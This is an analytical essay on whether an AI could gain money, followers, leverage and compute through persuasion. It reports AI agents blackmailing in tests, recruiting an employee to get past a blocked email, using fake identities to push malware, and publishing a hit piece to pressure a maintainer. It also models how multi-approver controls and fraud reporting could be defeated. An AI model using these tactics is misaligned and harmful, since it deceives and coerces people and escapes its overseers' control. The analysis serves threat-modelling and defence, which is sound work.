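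Other users have helped spread particular AI personalities. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes "Spiral Personas", chatbot characters that talk in mystical language about spirals and awakening. Lopez traces nearly all of them to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. Users post short prompts, called seeds, that bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. They also save descriptions of a character so that it can continue on another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30 percent of the cases led to a project, such as an online forum, a website or a manifesto.

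These projects take real effort, and Lopez thinks most of the users would not normally have started one. The projects are perhaps the closest thing so far to missionary work for an AI. But the 30 percent figure covers only cases that came to light, and people who start public projects are much easier to notice. The press has named the movement Spiralism, Gizmodo reports, but a shared vocabulary doesn't mean that anyone is directing it, and unlike Aum's ministries, these users have no common plan to carry out.

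The most intense attachments appear in private chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The researchers used another AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and about 21 percent wrongly presented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after expressions of love or friendship, though people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express them.

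One of the 19 wrote as a prophet and tried to found a church. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. That person later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are. They do show that a chatbot can help change someone's beliefs completely without a commune or a human leader. But a person in this state would be a poor helper for a long, secret project, because they may alarm their family, attract the police or act on a new delusion that the AI did not intend.

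An AI would also need followers with particular skills. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that security experts and engineers would be the most practical recruits, but says they seem unusually resistant to becoming attached to chatbots. This is one person's impression, and Lai's study included skilled professionals who had built their work around GPT-4o. But they were attached to it as a good tool, which is a weaker motive for breaking the law. The same commenter imagines five slightly above-average people with different skills who trust one another completely because they all trust the same AI. Nobody has reported such a team, but it would be small enough to avoid many of Aum's problems with secrecy.

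### Would a god that answers prayers do better?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* concedes that converting adults to a religion is hard, and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest or adoption by rulers. It argues that conversion would be easier for an AI, since "a god that actually responds to prayers is a far, far easier sell." Asahara could talk to only a few people at a time, and his followers competed for his attention. An AI could give every follower a private teacher who remembers their troubles and is available at any hour.

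The obvious reply is that charismatic leaders owe much of their influence to their circumstances, because their followers were already looking for someone like them, as people in a country in crisis may look for a dictator. Asahara's record supports this. He was as charismatic with Tokyo's voters as with troubled young graduates, but only the graduates wanted what he offered. Cult leaders also use more than words. Another commenter on the essay points out that Charles Manson used drugs and power games to control his followers, and Senate investigators found strong evidence that Aum used drugs and sleep deprivation. A commune can also offer a home and new friends.

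An AI with a very large audience could get around part of this objection. Among hundreds of millions of users, some are always grieving, lonely or looking for a purpose, so the AI would not need to create the right circumstances. Suppose one in 10,000 of 700 million users became as devoted as a committed cult member, and one in 100 of those had a skill the AI needed. The AI would then have 700 skilled followers, more than twice as many as worked in Aum's science ministry. Both rates are guesses, but they suggest that finding enough followers might not be the main obstacle.

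It would be harder to keep such people and get them to work together in secret. Unlike a silent god, a chatbot that people worship can give wrong answers or contradict itself. Believers would also know that a company owned the chatbot and could retrain it or switch it off. Some GPT-4o users campaigned because of this, but it could lead others to doubt that the chatbot was divine.

According to the essay, an AI could target children, as religions have always done, if adults prove too resistant. That would take many years, while GPT-4o lasted only 641 days in ChatGPT. Starting early also doesn't guarantee loyalty. Barker found that a large majority of the first children born into the Unification Church have since left it.

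## How persuasion differs from bribery, blackmail and threats

Con artists and cult leaders rarely rely on persuasion alone. OneCoin paid its recruiters, and Aum kidnapped members who had left. An AI that began with only words could do neither, so it would have to persuade people until it had something to pay or threaten them with.

### What each kind of influence requires

The table sorts kinds of influence by what an AI would need before it could use them.

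| Kind of influence | Example | What the AI must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Pure persuasion | Arguing that a project deserves help | Access to someone who will listen |
| Flattery | Praising an engineer's work | Access to someone who will listen |
| Useful advice | Finding a mistake in a tax return | A listener, and knowledge the listener lacks |
| Impersonation | Writing as the engineer's boss | A listener, and enough detail to pass as someone else |
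| Promise | Offering a share of future profits | A listener who expects the AI to deliver |
| Bribe | Paying for a password | Money and a way to pay |
| Blackmail | Threatening to reveal an affair | A damaging secret and a way to release it |
| Threat | Threatening to wipe a company's files | The ability to cause the harm |

Promises are the hardest to classify. Anyone can make one, but people usually believe a promise because of something the promiser already has, such as money or a good reputation.

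An AI could bluff by offering money it doesn't have or claiming to know a secret it doesn't. If persuasion is influence that needs only words, a bluff counts as persuasion, even though the target experiences it as a bribe or a threat. It is likely to fail once the target asks for proof.

Philosophers make a similar distinction. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does, and separates it from persuasion and manipulation. *Coercive Wage Offers* summarizes the philosopher Robert Nozick's account, in which a coercer tries to make someone act by proposing to change the consequences. "If you install this update, the power grid will fail" is a warning if the speaker is only predicting the failure, and a threat if the speaker would cause it. An AI could give the warning with only knowledge or a good lie, but it would need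 control of the grid to carry out the threat.

Scholars disagree about whether offers, such as an offer of work, can ever be coercive. That matters little here, because an offer must be backed by money just as a threat must be backed by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates coercion with the power of states and other forceful or violent agents, and software on rented computers lacks that kind of power.

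*Thought Branches* (2025) sorts AI behavior along similar lines, classifying how models respond when they learn that someone plans to shut them down. A model may accept the decision, make a professional appeal against it, impersonate the chief executive to cancel the order, or distract the person in charge with a fake message about a personal emergency. It may also hint at damaging information about that person or openly threaten to reveal it, and only these last two responses require the model to know a secret.

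### Why anyone would believe the AI

Someone offered a bribe by an AI has to judge whether it can pay and whether it will. Suppose an AI offers an engineer £50,000 for a password, and she would want at least £20,000 to make up for the risk of losing her job. The offer is worth taking only if the chance that the AI pays is above 40 percent, since 40 percent of £50,000 is £20,000.

A new AI would struggle to convince someone that it would pay a promised bribe. It has no property to show, no record of paying anyone, and no legal standing to sign an enforceable contract. Courts won't enforce a human criminal's bribe either, but human criminals can point to people they have paid before, and they expect to be around next year. An AI's developer might delete or retrain it before the payment was due.

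The AI can make its offer more attractive by paying part of the money in advance. If it sends the engineer £5,000 first, the offer is worth taking when £5,000 + *q* × £45,000 is more than £20,000, so *q*, the chance that the AI pays the rest, only has to be above one third. The advance also shows that the AI has money and can send it, which should raise her estimate of *q*. Romance-baiting scammers use the same method when they let a victim withdraw some cash. But the engineer could keep the £5,000 and report the AI.

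Blackmail is harder, because the target has to believe that the AI will keep quiet if she gives in. Suppose exposure would cost her the equivalent of £100,000, and the favor the AI wants would cost her £30,000. She thinks the chance of exposure is 80 percent if she refuses and 60 percent if she agrees, since the AI can keep copies and demand more later. Agreeing then reduces her expected loss from exposure by only £20,000, which is less than the favor would cost her, so she should refuse. An advance payment wouldn't solve this problem, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a file.

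A human proxy can do things that an AI lacks the standing to do, such as open a bank account, sign a lease or meet the target, who may never learn that an AI is involved. The AI still has to win over the proxy, but it may not need money to do that. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. Claude found evidence that the company had exaggerated a safety result, and managers told it to drop the matter. After the system blocked its email to outside auditors, Claude turned to Jenny, a nervous junior researcher who could post in a channel that Claude could only read.

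Claude gave Jenny evidence and listed the ways a person could get the information out. It warned her about the risk to her job, said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career, and told her "You wouldn't be alone" if she acted. It then drafted an innocent-sounding question, which she posted. Jenny was played by another AI, so this doesn't show that a real employee would have agreed. But her instructions barred her from suggesting going outside the company, so the plan to work through her came from Claude. Lynch and colleagues saw similar behavior in some other models but had no reliable way to measure how often it happened.

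Impersonation gets around the credibility problem by borrowing someone else's record. An email that appears to come from the engineer's boss needs no payment in advance. An invented person has no record to borrow, as one AI agent found in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills with open access to the Internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. It complained to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*), but the maintainer refused.

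AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and it can't say how far the agent understood that these were real people. It also warns that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. Still, the maintainer had no reason to trust unknown accounts, however many there were.

### Whether an AI has anything to offer

Much of what people call persuasion is partly an exchange. A car salesman can offer a test drive, an employer can offer a salary and a title, and a new acquaintance may offer romance. Intelligence by itself gives an AI none of these. If most of a persuasive person's success comes from having something to give, an AI that talks well but has nothing to offer may not get far.

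The gap between fake investments and fake charities supports this objection. But the con artists had nothing real to give beyond a small early payout, so the appearance of an exchange can be enough for a while.

A stronger reply is that an AI does have something valuable to give: good advice and company. Many people already consult a chatbot about their work, health and relationships, and some GPT-4o users campaigned to bring the model back because they missed it. A company might also come to depend on an AI adviser with an excellent record, as in Sotala's scenario.

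This reply works better for some AIs than for others. An AI that was extraordinary only at persuasion could give only ordinary business advice. Its users could get the same advice from a competing assistant for a few pounds a month, so few would break the law in return for it. Companionship is harder to replace, since someone attached to one chatbot may not want another.

Once someone depends on what an AI gives them, the AI can also threaten to take it away. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a lonely user it will stop talking to him unless he does it a favor. His dependence gives the AI a hold over him without money, force or a secret. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that accounts of coercion often compare a proposal with a baseline, the target's situation before the proposal. The chatbot's proposal is an offer of company if the baseline is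 a life without the chatbot, but a threat to end that company if the baseline is his life last week.

### How persuasion could create leverage

An AI could persuade people to donate money and then spend it on bribes. On an optimistic reading of the donation experiment, a million conversations would raise £213,000, enough for four bribes of £50,000. Fraud could bring in far more. Only the donors would have to believe in a cause, since the people taking the bribes would just want the money.

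People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and mistakes at work, so an AI that keeps a record of these conversations could use them for blackmail. How useful the record is depends on whether any of these people have access to systems the AI wants to control. Suppose 500 employees can get into a data center's control systems, all of them use the AI as an assistant, and one in a hundred has told it something that could ruin them. The AI would then have blackmail material on about five of them. It could also create such material by persuading an employee to break a minor rule and saving the messages.

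Some blackmail doesn't need a real secret. Bengio and colleagues say that people already misuse AI to generate fake intimate images and material for blackmail.

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to create leverage using only a blog post. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Shambaugh rejected a small code change from an account that was evidently an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a post it had written attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that he believes it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He responded by publicizing what it had done.

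The agent needed no money or private information, so an AI could easily apply this kind of pressure. But it published the attack before making any demand. The harm was already done, so Shambaugh had little to gain by giving in. A blackmailer loses leverage in the same way once the secret is public.

Using leverage also carries risks that persuasion avoids. A donor who believes in the cause has no reason to call the police, but someone who is bribed or threatened knows that something is wrong. If one blackmail victim went public, other users would stop confiding in the assistant, and its developer would probably shut it down.

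### What the blackmail tests measured

In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces to test what AI agents would do with leverage they already had. In the best-known scenario, the AI read in company emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes threatened to expose him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failing and doing harm, and said that real workplaces usually offer other options.

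These tests show that the models would use a secret, but not that they could obtain one, because the researchers wrote the compromising emails and put them where the AI would read them. The engineer was also fictional, so the tests don't show whether a real one would have given in.

Later Claude models stopped blackmailing in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame the earlier models' safety training, which consisted mostly of chats and did not cover work with tools such as email. When they showed Claude Sonnet 4 thousands of examples in which an AI passed up similar chances to do harm, its rate of harmful behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was zero, and Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect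 score, according to Heise's *Anthropic finds answer*.

A perfect score on a well-known blackmail test may not mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It may also have recognized the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing it was being evaluated. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from several companies on the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. None took the harmful action in 48 runs, but a real test would need harder and less public scenarios, according to the paper.

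In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. But it got the secret by searching files rather than by winning anyone's confidence, and it was acting for a user who supplied the motive and could deliver the threat in person.

### Whether this still counts as persuasion alone

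Suppose an AI talks donors into giving it £213,000 and then bribes four administrators. This still counts as succeeding by persuasion alone on the two looser readings of "alone", since sending a payment takes only ordinary competence. On the strictest reading, it stops counting once the AI pays the first bribe.

Bribery depends more on money and less on persuasive skill than persuasion does. An AI can repeat a good argument to another person with almost no extra effort, but each bribe leaves it with less money for the next. £50,000 is worth the same from a clumsy writer as from a brilliant one, although skill would still help the AI choose whom to approach and convince them that it will pay. Beyond that, its progress would depend on how much money it had raised and how many people's agreement it needed.

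## Why persuading individuals may not move an organization

An accountant who believes everything an AI tells her may still be unable to send it £1 million, because her manager also has to approve the payment. Employees sometimes steal, make mistakes or fall for tricks, so most large organizations try to limit the damage any one person can do. To get past these safeguards, an AI would have to win over several people before any of them reported it.

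### How organizations avoid relying on one person

A multi-person control is a rule that two or more people must agree to an important action. Companies usually combine such rules with other checks.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom or what a persuader must overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Separated duties | Different people request, approve, make and record a payment | Everyone in the sequence, or whoever assigns the jobs |
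| Two signatures | Two named people must approve anything above a set amount | Both signatories |
| Second-channel check | An employee confirms a request by a route the requester didn't supply, such as a phone number already on file | The real person at the other end |
| Independent audit | Someone with no part in the transaction checks the records later | The auditor, or the records the auditor sees |
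| Two-person rule | Two authorized people must be present, each able to spot a wrong move by the other | Two people who are watching each other |

The two-person rule is best known for its use with nuclear weapons. The American military does not let anyone be alone with one, and two officers in a missile launch center must turn their keys together. But the rule covers the people who handle and fire the weapons, not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

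Signatures can stop a payment before it happens, but an audit usually comes afterward. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, compiled its members' reports of 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and 56 percent of the organizations recovered nothing. An auditor's discovery a year later might not matter to an AI that had already turned the money into something useful.

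### What three approvers do to the odds

Suppose an AI wants a company to make a payment that three people must approve. Each agrees with probability 0.3, refuses quietly with probability 0.5 and reports the approach with probability 0.2. The AI asks them in turn and stops when one declines.

If an AI must persuade three approvers in turn, and each has a 30 percent chance of agreeing and a 20 percent chance of reporting it, all three agree in 2.7 percent of attempts (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Someone reports the AI in 27.8 percent of attempts (0.2 + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2)), because it reaches the second and third approvers only if the earlier ones agree. In the other 69.5 percent, someone refuses but tells nobody, so the AI can try again.

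If it keeps trying until it succeeds or someone reports it, and the probabilities never change, its chance of success is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 27.8), or about 9 percent. With only one approver, the chance would be 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other persuaders.

| Persuader | Agree / refuse quietly / report | One approver | Two approvers | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
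| Ordinary | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 60 percent | 26 percent | 9 percent |
| Strong | 0.6 / 0.25 / 0.15 | 80 percent | 60 percent | 42 percent |
| Extraordinary | 0.9 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 95 percent | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| Ordinary but rarely reported | 0.3 / 0.69 / 0.01 | 97 percent | 87 percent | 66 percent |

Requiring three approvers protects well against an ordinary persuader but poorly against an extraordinary one. This remains largely true with more approvers. With ten, the ordinary persuader's chance of success falls to about 1 in 50,000, while the extraordinary one still succeeds 52 percent of the time.

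The controls also depend heavily on people reporting attempts to persuade them. A persuader who wins agreement only 30 percent of the time, but is reported only 1 percent of the time, would get past all three approvers in two cases out of three, after about 24 attempts on average. An AI might therefore gain more from making its requests seem innocent than from making them more convincing, since people have no reason to report a request that merely seems mistaken.

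Reports also don't always lead to action, as Madoff's long-running fraud showed. If half of all reports led to no action, the ordinary persuader's chance against three approvers would rise from 9 percent to 16 percent.

No experiment has tested whether an AI could persuade 90 percent of people to agree to something that might get them fired. Agreement rates for much smaller requests are well below that. For example, 54 percent of people clicked a link in a tailored email. But an approver in a real organization may not realize that a request is risky. A manager who signs a hundred invoices a month probably approves nearly all of them, because nearly all are genuine. If an AI can make its request look like the others, it might get 90 percent agreement without unusual persuasive skill. A bill for computing time would be easier to pass off as routine than a request to hand over a weapon.

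### When approvers don't judge separately

The calculation assumes that each approver makes up their own mind. The next table keeps the ordinary persuader but changes how the decision works.

| How the decision works | One attempt succeeds | Repeated attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Three people judge separately | 2.7 percent | 9 percent |
| Later approvers mostly defer to the first | 19 percent | 46 percent |
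| All three rely on the same false evidence | 30 percent | 60 percent |
| A chief can override the other approvers | 30 percent | 60 percent |

The table models deference by assuming that once the first person has signed, each later approver agrees with probability 0.8, refuses quietly with probability 0.15 and reports with probability 0.05. The later approvers still add some protection, but less than you would expect from their number.

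Shared evidence can remove the protection that comes from requiring several approvers. If three approvers see the same forged contract and either all believe it or none do, requiring three signatures protects no better than requiring one. Usually the overlap is partial. Suppose half of the AI's forgeries are good enough that each approver agrees with probability 0.55, and the other half are poor enough that each agrees with probability 0.05. Each approver would still agree 30 percent of the time on average, but all three would agree 8.3 percent of the time, about three times as often as if they had judged independently.

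If a chief can override everyone else, the AI only has to convince the chief instead of three approvers. An AI could also bribe or threaten approvers, but it would need money or leverage over them.

### The video call that cost Arup $25 million

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about the need for a secret transaction, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to Fortune (2024), the employee had doubts but put them aside after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

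The colleagues were deepfakes, realistic AI-generated imitations of real people. Harvey Kong's *'Everyone looked real'* quotes a police superintendent saying that in this group call "everyone you see is fake". According to police findings in *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator's question, the fraudsters had apparently made the video in advance from public recordings of the chief financial officer, so nobody on the call could respond to the employee. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

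The second-channel check was the control that clearly failed. The employee was right to doubt the message, and talking to several colleagues seems like a sensible way to confirm it. But the fraudsters had arranged that conversation too, so the message and the group's apparent agreement came from the same source. According to the design magazine Dezeen, the employee discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. Checking with headquarters before the first transfer would probably have saved the money.

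In their accounts, the police, the government and Arup do not say whether the company required a second person to approve the transfers. Either a second approver was also deceived or failed to check, or one employee had the power to send away HK$200 million. The fraudsters didn't need to break into Arup's systems because they convinced someone with the authority to pay. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, told the World Economic Forum in *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) that "none of our systems were compromised".

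Deference probably helped the scammers. A Hong Kong police inspector told The Standard, a local newspaper, that subordinates generally don't interrupt their supervisors. He added that scammers claim to be busy and leave as soon as they have given instructions, so victims never ask for clarification.

Humans committed this fraud using an AI-generated video that could not hold a conversation. An AI that could talk and move convincingly in a live call would defeat some of the tests the police recommended, such as questioning the caller or asking them to turn their head. Calling the real person back is a better defense because it doesn't require anyone to spot a fake. IFEC (2025), a Hong Kong investor-education body, recommends this, along with agreeing on a secret code word in advance. An AI could defeat a call to a known number only by taking over the phone line, which requires hacking, or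 by persuading the real chief financial officer.

### When the order comes from the top

In a more recent fraud, in February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which draws on reporting by Corriere della Sera, explains how the fraudsters made the request believable. They claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting itself, and the amount was normal for such a deal. The chairman then got a call from someone who sounded like a prominent lawyer he knew personally, but the voice was an AI copy. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details.

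The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million left the bank. More than one person handled the transfers, but the staff who made the payments were following the chairman's order. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, reports that Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. This later check limited the damage after the earlier ones had failed. Fideuram recovered more than half of the money, but about €36 million is still missing.

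ACFE's figures also suggest that controls work less well against people in charge. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds, but their frauds caused a median loss of $475,000 and typically lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and 8 months for ordinary employees. Executives have access to more money, which may explain much of the difference in losses. Even so, investigators blamed 19 percent of all the frauds mainly on someone overriding an existing control, and another 33 percent mainly on a lack of controls.

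Most of those executives knew they were stealing, whereas Fideuram's chairman thought he was helping his parent company. An AI could exploit either kind of leader, but the honest one may be easier to use because he has nothing to hide and gives orders confidently. A company can protect itself by letting no one waive the call-back rule, including the chairman, but then someone has to be willing to tell him to wait.

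### When employees work together

ACFE's data show how much more an organization loses when several people take part in a fraud.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51 percent | $55,000 |
| Two | 18 percent | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31 percent | $324,000 |

The median loss with three or more perpetrators was almost six times the loss with one. ACFE thinks this is partly because people working together can get around controls that would stop one person. This fits the calculation, in which three approvers are a serious obstacle until they all agree.

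Defeating a two-signature rule can't be the whole reason that frauds with accomplices cost more. The accomplices were often outsiders, such as suppliers or customers, rather than colleagues whose signatures the fraudster needed. Among cases with accomplices, the median loss was $200,000 when they included other employees, $240,000 when they included suppliers and $372,000 when they included customers. A larger theft may also need more people, in which case the size of the fraud determines the number of accomplices.

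Nearly half of the fraudsters found at least one partner, but ACFE counts only frauds that happened and that someone investigated. If a bookkeeper suggests a theft to a colleague and the colleague refuses, there is no loss to record. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how likely an approver is to say yes. The figures also show little about what an AI could achieve with words alone, because most of these people stood to gain money.

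The evidence on reporting is more encouraging. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits did, and 55 percent of the tips came from employees. Although 83 percent of the organizations had outside audits, those audits were the first to detect fewer than 5 percent of the frauds. If an AI tried to use an organization's staff, an uneasy colleague would probably be a greater threat to it than the auditors.

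### Trying many organizations before word spreads

An AI that wants only money can get it from any company. Suppose it makes one attempt at each of 100 companies, and at each company it needs three approvals and has a 2.7 percent chance of getting them all. It would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but it would also provoke about 28 reports. The strategy works only if the attempts are independent and the AI gets what it wants before those reports lead to a general warning.

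Recent frauds suggest that warnings spread slowly and don't always help. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), three people face US charges over a scheme that took about $129 million. The victims listed in Heaton's *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (2026) include a Missouri hospital system that lost nearly $5 million, a Florida pet food company that lost $5.2 million and a British technology company that reportedly lost about $11.5 million. Prosecutors say the thefts took place between 2024 and 2026. None of the three defendants has been convicted, and lawyers for one deny the charges.

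Heaton, a technology adviser, blames the companies' payment procedures rather than the quality of the fakes. In his account, a fake chief executive asked for a confidential payment, then a fake lawyer called with the details. The second call made it seem that someone had already checked the request. The Fideuram fraud worked similarly and became public only seven months later.

Publicity can also fail to prevent fraud. Hong Kong police publicized the Arup fraud because it was the first of its kind in the city. Yet in May 2024, an employee of another multinational company there spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call with a fake chief financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million. But the loss was only about a fiftieth of Arup's, and nobody knows how many other attempts failed because employees had heard the warning.

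Trying many organizations helps much less when only a few have what the AI needs. Thousands of companies have money, but few run the largest data centers, and even fewer organizations control nuclear weapons. An AI that failed with one of these would have few others to try, and the rest would probably hear about the attempt.

### One AI advising everyone

There is a good case that controls will keep working. Some controls leave no room for persuasion at the moment of decision. If a bank's software requires two approvals to release a payment, nobody can persuade an employee to release it with only one, though someone might persuade an administrator to change the setting. ACFE found that median losses were 53 percent lower at organizations that actively monitored their data for signs of fraud, and 50 percent lower at those with surprise audits. Organizations with these controls may also be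 better run in other ways, which may explain part of the difference.

AI could also strengthen an organization's checks. A model can compare every invoice with past payments without the fatigue or fear of offending the chairman that might affect a human reviewer, and existing models are good at detecting phishing emails. If a misaligned AI had to get its requests past another company's AI as well as three humans, it would face a reviewer with different weaknesses from theirs.

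However, an AI inside the organization could remove the approvers' independence without breaking any rule. Suppose a clerk asks the company's assistant whether a supplier is genuine, a manager asks it to summarize the supplier's record, and an auditor asks it which payments look unusual. Each is doing their job and thinks the others have checked separately. But if the assistant is lying, all three have relied on one false source, as the Arup employee did. Three approvals would then give roughly the protection of one, which in the example raises the AI's chance from 9 percent to 60 percent. The chance could be even higher, since people who have relied on the assistant for months would probably agree with it more readily than with a stranger.

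People already miss mistakes made by AI. In 2025 a British police force's case for banning visiting football fans cited an earlier match that an AI tool had invented, and the ban went ahead. This was an error, not manipulation, but people could have missed a deliberate lie in the same way.

Such an assistant might also interfere with reports. Of the people who used a formal channel to report fraud at the organizations in ACFE's data, 46 percent used a web form and 34 percent used email. People who didn't use a formal channel often went to their supervisor. If the same AI sorted the forms, handled the email and advised the supervisor, it could delay a report or make it look unimportant. This would weaken the safeguard that matters most in the calculation. The AI would find it harder to silence people outside the company, such as customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips.

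Human advisers have always had biases and private aims. Organizations have mostly coped, partly because each adviser reached only a few people and had rivals who disagreed. A single AI that advised everyone would have neither limit. Using assistants from different developers would restore some disagreement, unless the models shared faults or cooperated.

An organization could also keep one approver who doesn't use the assistant. In the example, if two approvers relied on the AI's evidence and the third judged separately, the AI's chance of success would fall from 60 percent to 26 percent. Separate judgment would help much less against an extraordinary persuader, but checking a fact independently might still be enough. An approver who phones the supplier and learns that it never sent an invoice has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how well the AI argues.

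Organizations may not keep such people. When an AI assistant is nearly always right, the extra phone call looks like a waste of time, and a company that drops it can pay its bills faster. Even then, the AI would owe its position mainly to its usefulness, like the adviser in Sotala's scenario. An outside AI that was only persuasive would still have to get past the approvers, starting with whoever answered its first message.

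## How persuasion could become computing power and technical help

In the classic argument, money and followers matter mainly because an AI could use them to become more capable. If it found a seller, it could buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself or train a better model. It could also persuade human AI researchers to help, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested, but it would have to find the right people and know what to ask them for.

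### Renting computers through a human proxy

An AI would need a human to sign a rental contract for it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which AIs tell their human allies how to make money, and the allies rent servers and acquire property where the AIs can run without being shut down. Everything would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might find the danger hard to detect.

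Leading AI models run on specialized chips called GPUs. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks 75 providers, gives a median rental price of $5.45 an hour for each of the newest chips in November 2026. At that price, renting a rack of 72 chips costs about $390 an hour, or $3.4 million a year.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text the newest racks could produce with Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the AI industry. From those figures, one rack could run an estimated 300 copies of the model at a normal speed on long tasks, where each copy has to keep a book's worth of text in view. Each copy would cost about $1.30 an hour. On shorter tasks, the rack could run about 3,600 copies at 11 cents an hour each.

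| Money raised | Racks it would rent for a year | Copies on long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| £213,000 (about $280,000), from a million donation conversations | One rack, for a month | 300 |
| $48.7 million, from one call-center fraud network | 14 | 4,200 |
| $4 billion, from OneCoin | 1,160 | 350,000 |
| $20 billion, from Madoff's customers | 5,800 | 1.7 million |

The table is generous to the AI because it assumes that all the money can be spent, which was never true for Madoff or OneCoin. The last row is also unrealistic because nobody could quietly rent 12 percent of the roughly 48,000 such racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

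Even 350,000 copies would be a small share of the world's AI. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents could run at once on the chips that memory makers can supply from 2025 through 2027. The range is 33 million to 171 million with the most capable models, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, or about 1.9 billion with a cheaper one. Karnofsky argues that AIs with only human-level skills could defeat humanity by outnumbering it, with hundreds of millions of AIs or more. In his main scenario, humans create this huge population themselves because it is profitable. A fraud as large as OneCoin would not pay for anything close to that many.

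The same money will soon buy more AI performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, even though the newest chips have become more expensive to rent. If this continued for two years, $280,000 would buy as much performance as $47 million does now. But prices would fall for everyone else too, including the companies and governments trying to stop the AI.

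The AI may not even be able to copy itself. Most leading developers keep their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own computers. Until someone gets the weights out, the AI can't run on servers rented elsewhere. It could run a downloadable model on them instead, but that would be a different AI, with no particular reason to share its goals. And if the AI's only unusual ability is persuasion, more copies would let it hold more conversations but wouldn't make it better at science or engineering.

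### Training a model or building a data center

An AI that wanted to become more intelligent, rather than run more copies of itself, might try to pay to train a better model. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The OneCoin fraud took in several times that much.

But the final training run is only a small part of the expense. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. Costs have since risen. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026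 alone, though that includes serving its customers.

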